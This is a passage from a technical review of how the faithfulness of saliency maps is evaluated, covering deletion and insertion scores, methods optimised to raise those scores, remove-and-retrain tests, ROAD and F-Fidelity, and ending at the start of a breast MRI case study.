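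CAM (class activation mapping) won the pointing game instead. It is the predecessor of Grad-CAM and works only on networks with a particular final stage. With ResNet50, CAM hit the annotated object in VOC photographs 90.6% of the time and RISE 88.9%. On COCO, CAM led by 58.4% to 55.6%. Petsiuk and colleagues respond that pointing accuracy may not correlate with what causes the classifier's decisions. That is right in principle, but their results don't show a conflict between the tests, because the pointing game and the deletion and insertion scores came from different photographs and differently trained networks, and the ImageNet comparison did not include CAM.

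### What the areas leave out

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, raised two objections. One is that the areas, like AOPC, depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. They rescaled the values of a bird photograph's saliency map several times without changing their order. The resulting maps ranged from a broad glow to a small bright spot, but all had the same deletion and insertion areas.

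Gomez and colleagues also object that both procedures feed the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. They took 100 photographs of birds at successive stages of masking and unblurring, recorded how a ResNet50 represented each one internally, and projected these representations onto a plane with those of 500 unaltered photographs. With 40% of the pixels masked, the images already lay well away from the unaltered ones. Blurred images also lay outside that group, though less far. The deletion and insertion scores therefore share this problem with AOPC, although the projection doesn't show how much the problem distorts the scores. Gomez and colleagues suggest always leaving some object in the image for the classifier to recognise. Other researchers have tried retraining the classifier or filling the gaps more naturally.

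Gomez and colleagues proposed three measures to complement the areas, all of which use the values in the map. They first rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

- Sparsity is the maximum value divided by the mean. It is high if the map concentrates on a small area.
- Deletion correlation is the linear correlation between the value of each region and the drop in the class score when the program masks it.
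- Insertion correlation is the same for the rise in the class score when the program restores each region.

The two correlations measure a property called calibration. In a perfectly calibrated map, a region with twice the value of another has twice the effect on the class score.

In the cow example, the deletion steps of map 1 lower the score by 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. If the map gives the regions the values 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, its deletion correlation is 0.93 and its sparsity is 2.2. With the values 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, the ranking and both areas stay the same, but the deletion correlation falls to 0.45 and the sparsity to 1.4. The new measures reflect that the second set of values makes the grass look almost as important as the head.

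On the bird classifier, RISE had a deletion correlation of 0.57, and the other maps of the same network had correlations between 0.31 and 0.36. The insertion correlations were all slightly negative, from −0.12 to −0.04, so the values in the maps had almost no linear relation to the rises in class score. Insertion areas were also low, at most 0.27. Perhaps the class score rose only once much of the bird was sharp again, so that the biggest rises came from regions the maps ranked low.

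RISE did best on ImageNet, but on the bird images Grad-CAM++ had the best deletion area and Score-CAM, another variant of Grad-CAM, had the best insertion area.

These additions have limits that Gomez and colleagues partly concede. Sparsity doesn't involve the classifier, so a map with one bright dot in an arbitrary place scores very well. The correlations come from the same off-distribution inputs as the areas under the curves. They also treat a region's effect as fixed, although it depends on what the program has already removed. If an image shows two cows, removing the second causes a large drop in the classifier's output only because the first is already gone. Gomez and colleagues left it to future user studies to test whether sparse or well-calibrated maps are easier to use.

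### Methods that mask the image as the test does

RISE maps and deletion scores both come from hiding parts of an image and recording the class score. If hiding a part causes an odd reaction in the classifier, the RISE map includes that reaction and then gets a better deletion score for predicting it. Grad-CAM lacks this advantage because it never alters the image.

In an extreme case, the method and the test are the same calculation. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) discusses a test for text that removes each word on its own and correlates the resulting drops in the classifier's output with the importance values in the map. Occlusion on text uses those same drops as its importance values, so its correlation is always 1 by definition and provides no new information about occlusion.

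Deletion and insertion are less circular than that because they change many pixels cumulatively. In the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues, occlusion also came last on both scores for both networks, even though it masks the image, as the scores do.

Scores may also depend on whether the explanation method and the test use the same values to replace missing features. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) compared methods that use zero internally to represent a missing feature, but used random values in the deletion and insertion tests. Some methods did poorly, and the authors suspected that this mismatch was the cause. They repeated the tests with five constant values between 0 and 1. Their own method, which looks for the worst possible change to the features instead of assuming a replacement, was among the best in every test. This is consistent with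 their suspicion, but they also had an interest in their own method doing well.

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) designed a method, SHAPE, to game the scores. Like RISE, SHAPE covers an image with random masks, but it measures how far the class score falls, on average, when a pixel is hidden. Most of the resulting maps are scattered blotches that people cannot interpret. On ResNet50, SHAPE nevertheless had an insertion area of 0.771 and a deletion area of 0.104, compared with 0.684 and 0.223 for Grad-CAM. RISE did about the same as SHAPE on insertion (0.769) and better on deletion (0.091). On the larger ResNet101, SHAPE beat RISE on both. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the scores are unreliable and that people must take part in evaluation.

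The conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. An unreadable map is implausible, but it may still be faithful, and Chowdhury and colleagues themselves describe their maps as faithful to the model. SHAPE is also much closer to RISE than its maps suggest. The average class score over all masks is fixed, so if the masks that show a pixel score above average, the masks that hide it must score below average. Given the same masks, and enough of them, the two definitions imply

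SHAPE(λ) = constant + p/(1 − p) · RISE(λ),

where λ is a pixel and p is the probability that a mask leaves it visible. The two methods then rank all pixels identically and get identical areas. In practice, p was 0.1 for SHAPE and 0.5 for RISE, and each used only a few thousand masks, so the maps differ. The experiment mainly shows that RISE with much heavier masking scores about as well as ordinary RISE, even when its maps become unreadable.

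### The score as a target

Researchers hesitate to search for the map with the highest score because of Goodhart's law, which *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score may track faithfulness well among methods designed for other reasons, but it may not do so among methods designed to raise the score.

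Zhou and Shah tested this worry on a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. For each sentence, they searched for the ranking of words with the best combined deletion and insertion score. The average sentence in their data has 19 words, too many to try every ranking, so they built rankings one word at a time and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each stage. The rankings they found scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.006 for random rankings.

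These rankings also did well, on average, on tests that the search had not optimized for, including some with known right answers. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search exploited quirks of the classifier, and they recommend wider use of such searches. They also point out that, conversely, for every attribution method there is some test on which it scores best, such as one measuring how closely a map resembles that method's own output. Scoring best on a test is therefore weak evidence for a method without a separate reason to trust the test.

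Others have found the scores easier to exploit when they can change the classifier. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a text classifier's scores on removal and restoration tests without changing its predictions or explanations on normal inputs. This is possible because the scores depend on the classifier's output for sentences with words missing, which it never receives in ordinary use.

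### From an area to a choice of pixels

An image has far more pixels than a sentence has words, so a search through rankings would take too long. In October 2026, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, published a method called Ra-NEM that avoids the search. It trains a neural network to produce maps with a high insertion area. They start from the fact that the insertion area is an average. For an image with d pixels,

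insertion area = (1/d) · Σ s(k), summed over k = 1, …, d,

where s(k) is the class score when only the k highest-ranked pixels keep their original values. If a program draws k at random, s(k) is on average equal to the whole area. Raising the area therefore amounts to choosing the top k pixels well for a random k. One training step runs as follows:

1. A masking network, which reads the internal signals of the classifier, gives every pixel a value.
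2. The program draws k, adds random noise to the values and selects the k pixels with the highest results.
3. It replaces all other pixels with zeros, with a blurred version of the image or with noise, choosing among the three at random.
4. The classifier runs on the result, and the program adjusts the masking network so as to raise the class score. The classifier itself never changes.

The noise in step 2 follows a Gumbel distribution, so the selection is equivalent to drawing k pixels one at a time without replacement, where a pixel with value a has weight eᵃ. This exposes the network to different selections, and the computation needed to draw them doesn't grow with k, unlike in older techniques.

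Another difficulty is that selection is all or nothing. A slight change in a pixel's value usually leaves the selected set unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Møller and colleagues keep the hard selection when they run the classifier, but calculate the adjustments as if each pixel faded in smoothly around the value of the k-th pixel.

The same pixel ranking is used for every number of pixels k. It can be the best ranking for every k only if the best set of k pixels is always part of the best set of k + 1. This fails if, for example, the head is the best single region in an image of a cow, but the two halves of the body make the best pair. Møller and colleagues call the condition unrealistic for many models. The network can still be trained when the condition fails, but it can only learn a compromise between different values of k.

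They trained the network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with six values of k per image, and tested it on 1,000 others. Their measure was the insertion area minus the deletion area:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, ViT is a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches, and NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a masking network. Ra-NEM led on three of the four classifiers but came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that it can focus on the wrong area because it predicts maps from what it learned in training, whereas most of the other methods work out each image's map from scratch. But it is much faster than RISE, taking 0.003 seconds per map on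 ResNet50 compared with 9.2 seconds.

The lead over RISE on ResNet50 is small, and it was the only difference on that classifier that did not meet the paper's strict threshold for statistical significance. When Møller and colleagues trained the network five more times, the results ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, all below the figure in the main comparison but above RISE.

The test uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. Both occur in training, so the results could reflect Ra-NEM's adaptation to these replacements. However, a version trained only with noise, which the test doesn't use, scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full version's 0.468. Ra-NEM had therefore not simply adapted to a particular replacement. It may still have adapted to images with most of their pixels missing, since every version was trained on such images.

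### Two different deletion curves

Møller and colleagues also state that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area when both use the same replacement for missing features. This holds for the curve their formula defines, but not for the deletion curve of Petsiuk and colleagues. Møller and colleagues describe removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but their formula removes the least relevant features first and plots one minus the class score. The result is the insertion curve reversed from left to right and turned upside down. The equality therefore does not show that training for insertion would also improve the deletion area of Petsiuk and colleagues.

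*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) both state that inserting the most relevant pixels first yields the same images as deleting the least relevant first. For map 1 of the cow photograph, the formula of Møller and colleagues gives 1 − 0.6625 = 0.3375, while removing the head first, as Petsiuk and colleagues would, gives 0.2625.

Ra-NEM therefore trains only on images that keep the top-ranked pixels, and its performance when those pixels are removed has to be tested. In one encouraging result on ResNet50, the predicted class changed after an average of 16.8% of the input was replaced with zeros using Ra-NEM maps, compared with 24.2% using RISE maps.

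### Training on both curves

Two methods optimised these curves directly before Møller and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so. In April 2026, *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presented AHA, a network trained to optimise them, which needs 0.016 seconds per map. The paper cites Metric-Driven Attributions, a 2025 method that optimises the scores separately for each image and needs almost 14 seconds per map.

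AHA's training loss differs from Ra-NEM's. It is the deletion area minus the insertion area, with the most important parts removed first, so it covers both curves that Petsiuk and colleagues defined. During training, AHA also ranks regions rather than single pixels. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network trained on single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts that target the classifier's weaknesses. They therefore divide each image into a randomly sized and positioned grid of 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 regions, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. They replace the hard ranking with a table giving the degree to which each region holds each rank, which lets the program calculate adjustments smoothly.

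Optimising the scores was not enough for AHA to beat TIS, a method that removes patches of the image and does not optimise the scores. On a ViT, with results averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements, AHA scored 0.473 for insertion minus deletion, and TIS scored 0.496. AHA scored higher than TIS, at 0.527, only after three steps of further training on the image it was explaining. Those steps raise the score of the same map that is then tested.

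Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion proxy measures, and they checked whether the gain carried over to tests not used in training. On ROAD, which fills gaps with a noisy estimate from the neighbouring pixels, AHA without refinement scored 0.555, TIS 0.543 and Metric-Driven Attributions 0.498. On a score that also takes the values in the map into account, Metric-Driven Attributions led with 0.497, followed by AHA at 0.471 and TIS at 0.230. The gain therefore isn't confined to the exact scores in the loss, although both tests also alter the image in the order the map gives.

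A further experiment showed that learned explanations can fail when the classifier changes. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier on photographs in which every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle, until it recognised all sunglasses with the circle. They then applied an AHA network trained on the original classifier. Its maps marked the usual features of the class and missed the circle, because without refinement AHA computes its map from the image and the class alone, without using the classifier. The maps moved to the circle over one to five refinement steps. The network's good average score had been measured on the original classifier and didn't guarantee accurate maps for the retrained one.

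### A record insertion score from the wrong features

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, took the optimisation as far as they could to see what the insertion score rewards. For each image, their procedure, EQO, searches for five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image and give the highest output for the class. The average of the masks is the saliency map.

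On ResNet50 and ImageNet, EQO had an insertion area of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method and 0.480 for RISE. But EQO's maps were scattered fragments, and its deletion area of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison. Integrated gradients had the lowest insertion area, 0.154, and the best deletion area, 0.065. Zhang and McMillan used the same replacement for both scores, so these figures also confirm that a high insertion area doesn't guarantee a low deletion area.

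To find out where the high score came from, they looked inside the network. They switched off feature maps in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt most, until the class score of the intact image had fallen below half. The feature maps on this list had supported the original decision. Then they repeated the insertion test with all of them switched off, and calculated

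ρ = insertion area without these feature maps / normal insertion area.

On ResNet50, ρ was between 0.38 and 0.46 for existing methods, which means they lost more than half of their insertion area, while for EQO it was 0.82. When Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of feature maps at random, the areas hardly changed for any method. So EQO had found combinations of pixels that produce the right class score mostly through features that had mattered little to the decision it was supposed to explain.

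They also gave the program a black image and asked for a particular class. On ResNet50, it succeeded for 97.1% of the classes requested. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the pattern in the mask must have produced the result. This is the balloon problem of Petsiuk and colleagues on a much larger scale.

The problem is unrestricted optimisation more than the insertion score itself. Zhang and McMillan added a rule that blocks any adjustment that moves the network's internal signals further from their values on the intact image. The strictest version had an insertion area of 0.590, still above all existing methods, and a ρ of 0.42. Its success rate with black images fell to 0.1%. They caution that ρ can be used to rank methods but not to certify one, because every partly restored image changes the internal signals to some extent. Switching off feature maps also puts the network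 into an unnatural state.

Their result is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Shah's reassuring one on text, but the two searches differed greatly in what they could vary. Zhou and Shah could only order about 19 words, while EQO could set the visibility of about 50,000 pixels to any value between 0 and 1, which is enough freedom to draw a picture.

Ra-NEM and AHA fall in between. Both normally produce a map for an image they have not trained on, which makes it harder to tailor a pattern to that image. AHA has the further safeguard of working with regions, while Ra-NEM selects single pixels. Ra-NEM's map of a hammer marks the shaft and the outline of the head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. But an outline of visible pixels on a plain background is also a drawing of a hammer, and the classifier may be responding to that. The insertion area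 is equally high under either explanation. Measuring ρ for Ra-NEM, or running it on a black image, would help distinguish the two explanations, but Møller and colleagues report neither.

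## Retraining the classifier after pixels are removed

When the class score falls after pixels are deleted, the classifier may have lost evidence for the class, or it may be responding erratically because the image is off-distribution, meaning unlike its training images. The score alone cannot distinguish between these causes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to separate them in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by training a new classifier on images with the same parts missing.

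"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" measured, without using saliency maps, how much accuracy a classifier loses because altered images are unfamiliar to it. The experiment replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a ResNet50 trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held enough evidence to classify most photographs, and most of the first network's loss of accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

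### Remove and retrain

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. An attribution method produces a saliency map of a trained classifier's decision for every training and test image.
2. A program replaces a fixed share of the pixels in each image, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour.
3. A new network of the same design, with random starting weights, learns from the altered training images.
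4. The program measures the new network's accuracy on the altered test images and compares it with the accuracy after random removal of the same share.

A lower accuracy is better. ROAR scores an attribution method on a whole collection of images, so it cannot evaluate a single map.

Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet and two more specialised collections, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels according to 18 different rankings. They also ran a reversed test that kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. This made 540 altered collections, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Some of the accuracies on ImageNet were:

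| Ranking of the pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

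Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradients that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It and the other two basic methods did worse than the random ranking, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when 10% of the pixels were missing. SmoothGrad was mostly no better, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, far outperformed the random ranking on all three collections. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared maps.

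### A new classifier can use other evidence

Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they test is not the one the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from sheep in photographs with four equal regions: animal, ground, sky and trees. All the cows stand on grass and all the sheep on rock, so the animal and the ground each suffice to identify the class. The classifier has learned to use only the ground, and it guesses if the ground is missing. A retrained classifier uses whatever evidence remains. If both classes are equally common, the accuracies are:

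| Map | Original classifier, ¼ removed | Retrained, ¼ removed | Retrained, ½ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: ground first, the rest in random order | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| Unfaithful: animal first, ground second | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Random ranking | 88% | 100% | 92% |

On the original classifier, the faithful map does best. After retraining, removing one region makes no difference, because at least one of the animal and the ground always remains. When half the image is removed, the unfaithful map does best, because removing its top-ranked regions takes both the animal and the ground out of every photograph. With the faithful map, this happens in only a third of the photographs, because the map has no basis for ranking the animal above the sky or the trees.

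Hooker and colleagues expected that if they tested the removal of several different shares of the pixels, redundant evidence would show up as a sudden drop in accuracy. Such a drop shows when the last source of evidence has gone, but not which source the original classifier used. They also considered ROAR valid for deep networks because every pixel can contribute to a network's output. However, a network need not use all the evidence that could help it. When Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions, even the network trained with fully reliable captions relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs.

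An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of ROAR has the same weakness. Each input consists of 16 numbers, and only four of them carry a signal about the class, so a ranking that puts the other 12 first counts as the worst possible. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy drops quickly as the 12 are removed, which makes the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stays level until 75% of the numbers are gone. But the 16 numbers also share a source of noise about ten times as large as the signal, and a least-squares model uses the 12 to cancel it out. The early drop therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12, while retraining shows only that another model can be as accurate without them.

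### Evidence against a class stays behind

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random results on three small collections and traced them partly to the negative values in the maps. For example, if some cows in a collection have horns but many more goats do, horns get a negative value in the maps for "cow" and a high positive value in the maps for "goat". ROAR then removes the horns from the goat photographs and leaves them in the cow photographs. Only cows have horns in the altered collection, so the new classifier can use horns as a perfect sign of a cow, and its accuracy stays high even though the maps were right.

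This fits an earlier result. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values of the basic maps, so that strongly negative pixels also ranked high, the maps did slightly better than the random ranking.

Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the order, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. In their experiments, integrated gradients then consistently did better than SmoothGrad and plain gradients. They count this in the test's favour because theory predicts it, but this is weak support because the test is meant to check such predictions. Hooker and colleagues had found that the methods scored almost the same when the order was reversed.

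Cai and colleagues' proposal also reduces the role of the new classifier. Their fastest version, KAFT-C, retrains only the final layer of the classifier being explained. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. Its results can also contradict theory. On an ImageNet transformer, integrated gradients were almost indistinguishable from a random ranking.

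### The outline of the gap

A retrained classifier can also learn from the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a uniform colour. The retrained classifier can still predict the side from the position of the coloured patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a bad score even though the map marked the object correctly.

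To test how much the shape of the removed region reveals about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which record only whether each pixel is removed or kept. On CIFAR-10, with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

They describe the leak in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an altered image x′, a mask M and a class C,

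I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, and it largely determines the accuracy after retraining. The first term on the right is what the image adds when the mask is already known, which is the quantity the test should measure. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask would add when the altered image is already known. If a uniform colour marks every removed pixel, the image already shows the whole mask, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards the result.

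### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD (remove and debias) to hide the mask. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the direct neighbours contribute 0.4 and the diagonal ones 0.1, so the missing pixel becomes 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact fit. A network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a uniform colour, and many more when they were filled this way.

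Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. They then calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Rankings compared | Uniform colour | Filling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
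| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the removed pixels were replaced with a uniform colour, the order of removal changed the ranking completely. For example, smoothed integrated gradients came last of four related methods in one order and first in the other. This would happen if the outline of the removed pixels revealed the class, because accuracy would then stay high in both orders. High accuracy counts against a method when the most important pixels are removed first, but in its favour when the least important are removed first.

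ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods once the removed pixels were filled in from their neighbours. Evaluating one method took 33.3 seconds with ROAD, less than 1% of the 3,903 seconds it took with ROAR.

The agreement makes ROAD more reliable than ROAR, but two tests can agree and both be wrong. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images, because its filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which uses ROAD alongside deletion and insertion, says ROAD reduces some artefacts of removal but does not eliminate every effect of off-distribution inputs.

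### Solid shapes score better

ROAR and ROAD share a further weakness, which Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrated with two rankings that know nothing about the classifier. One removes scattered random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, ROAR gave these accuracies:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
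|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A network can reconstruct much of an image from scattered pixels, but not from its edges. Any map with large connected areas can therefore easily beat a random ranking of single pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. This difference in shape may explain some of the large lead that those two methods had.

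Song and colleagues then smoothed existing saliency maps with two simple filters that didn't use the classifier. Out of 81 comparisons, the two filters improved the ROAR result in 74 and 76 respectively, and the ROAD result in 76 and 78. They argue from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, that such a filter cannot add information about the classifier, so a better score doesn't prove that a map contains more of it. This is right, but smoothing can still make a map's ranking of pixels more accurate by averaging out noise. The comparison of pixels and rectangles is clearer evidence of a bias, because neither ranking contained any information about the classifier.

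Song and colleagues also give an example with two pixels, in which only the first determines the label. One set of maps marks whichever pixel the classifier is supposed to use. Another set always marks the first pixel. This set gets the better ROAR score because removing the pixel it marks always removes the label's only source, although the set reveals nothing about the classifier. They still consider ROAR and ROAD usable, but recommend reporting how fragmented the maps are along with the scores.

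### Preparing the classifier for missing parts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute that a falling class score is ambiguous. For a given trained classifier, the output changed because a program replaced part of the input. Asking how the classifier would have responded if it had been familiar with such inputs means asking about a different classifier.

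Their own objection is that the response can depend partly on chance. Suppose a language model has learned to label single words as positive or negative, and a test replaces the word with a placeholder. The model never saw the placeholder while learning this task, so its output depends largely on its random starting weights and its earlier training. A saliency map based on that output would partly reflect those random weights, whereas people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from its data.

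Hase and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six collections, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. When they searched for the words whose removal lowered the class score most, the drop was up to 24.16 points smaller than for an ordinary classifier. They take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs strongly affect the usual scores, but the new training may also have taught the classifier to rely on more words.

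This approach tests the same classifier that it explains. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied a similar method to the language model RoBERTa and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes training on the altered inputs part of its definition of faithfulness. But explaining an existing classifier this way would require retraining it first, so the explanation would describe a different classifier.

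*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original classifier unchanged and fine-tunes a copy of it on inputs with random parts removed. The test then removes a random sample of the top-ranked parts from each input, never more than was removed in training. The same copy can be used to test every attribution method. Because the parts removed in training don't depend on any saliency map, the copy cannot learn to infer the class from the shape of the removed area.

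Zheng and colleagues checked the test on maps of known relative quality, which they made by replacing growing shares of a map with noise. They then examined whether each test ranked the noisier maps lower. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and the correct order when the tests removed the top-ranked parts, with signs changed so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. "Sampling only" removes random samples as F-Fidelity does, but without further training.

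| Images and maps | Plain removal | ROAR | Sampling only | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the noisier Grad-CAM maps higher on both datasets. Sampling alone gave a perfect result in three of the four cases, so the further training mattered only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. When the tests kept the top-ranked parts instead, all four tests put the maps in the correct order every time, which supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping those parts. But noise also breaks a map into fragments, so a test could pass this check by responding to the shape of the maps.

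### Small disturbances instead of gaps

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) change every pixel slightly instead of removing any. They choose the direction of change that most damages the classification, then undo the changes in the order that the map ranks the pixels. A good map should restore the class score quickly. They tested 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of images and classifiers, and SmoothGrad performed best.

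Under ROAR, which removes pixels instead of changing them slightly, SmoothGrad mostly did worse than a random ranking. Nieradzik and colleagues derive their disturbances from the classifier's gradients, which may favour methods that also use gradients.

### Which question each test answers

The tests differ in which classifier they run and in what they do to the image, so they answer different questions:

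| Test | Classifier tested | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The explained one | How does it respond when the marked pixels disappear? |
| ROAR | A new one | Do the marked pixels include all the evidence a classifier could learn from? |
| Keep and retrain | A new one | Do the marked pixels hold enough evidence to learn the class? |
| KAFT-C | The explained one with a new final layer | Do the marked pixels preserve the features it extracts? |
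| ROAD | The explained one | How does it respond when an estimate from the surroundings replaces the marked pixels? |
| Training on gaps (Hase and colleagues) | The explained one, trained with gaps | How much does it depend on the marked words, given that it can handle gaps? |
| F-Fidelity | A copy with further training | Does a copy that can handle gaps depend on the marked parts? |
| Small disturbances | The explained one | Does it recover when the marked pixels return to their exact values? |

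Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for off-distribution inputs. It does so by replacing the classifier, which is why Shanklin and colleagues exclude it from their scheme for comparing tests of a fixed model. Researchers still use ROAR to draw conclusions about the original classifier. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels in the order ranked by its maps lowered retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, further than any rival method did. The paper concludes that its method most accurately identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. The result shows that the removed pixels held evidence that a new network could not replace from the rest of the image, but determining whether the original classifier relied on that evidence requires testing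 that classifier.

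## How the choice of replacement changes the ranking in a breast MRI classifier

Retraining makes a classifier familiar with incomplete images, but it also changes the classifier. Some classifiers can skip part of an image without retraining, so the missing part needs no replacement. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen compared skipping patches with three ordinary replacements on a classifier for breast MRI scans. A random ranking had almost the same deletion area as the best saliency maps when they painted the patches black, but it did far worse than those maps when the classifier skipped the patches.

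### The classifier and its maps

The classifier assigns an MRI scan of one breast to one of three classes: no lesion, benign or malignant. Poolpol and colleagues divided 1,022 scans into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier processes each 3D scan as a stack of 2D slices. A vision transformer extracts features from the patches of every slice, and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction. *Medical Slice Transformer* (2024) introduced this design so that networks pretrained on ordinary photographs could handle 3D scans.

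The classifier got 57% of the test scans right. It recognised 53% of the malignant ones, and 77% of its "malignant" predictions were correct. A weak classifier is still suitable for the test, because a faithful map should show what the classifier relied on whether or not the prediction was right. But the ranking of attribution methods might differ on a stronger classifier, as Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge.

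Most of the attribution methods in the study use the transformer's attention weights. The transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a classification token from which it later reads the prediction. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and the attention weights are the proportions in which it does so. The study compared seven methods:

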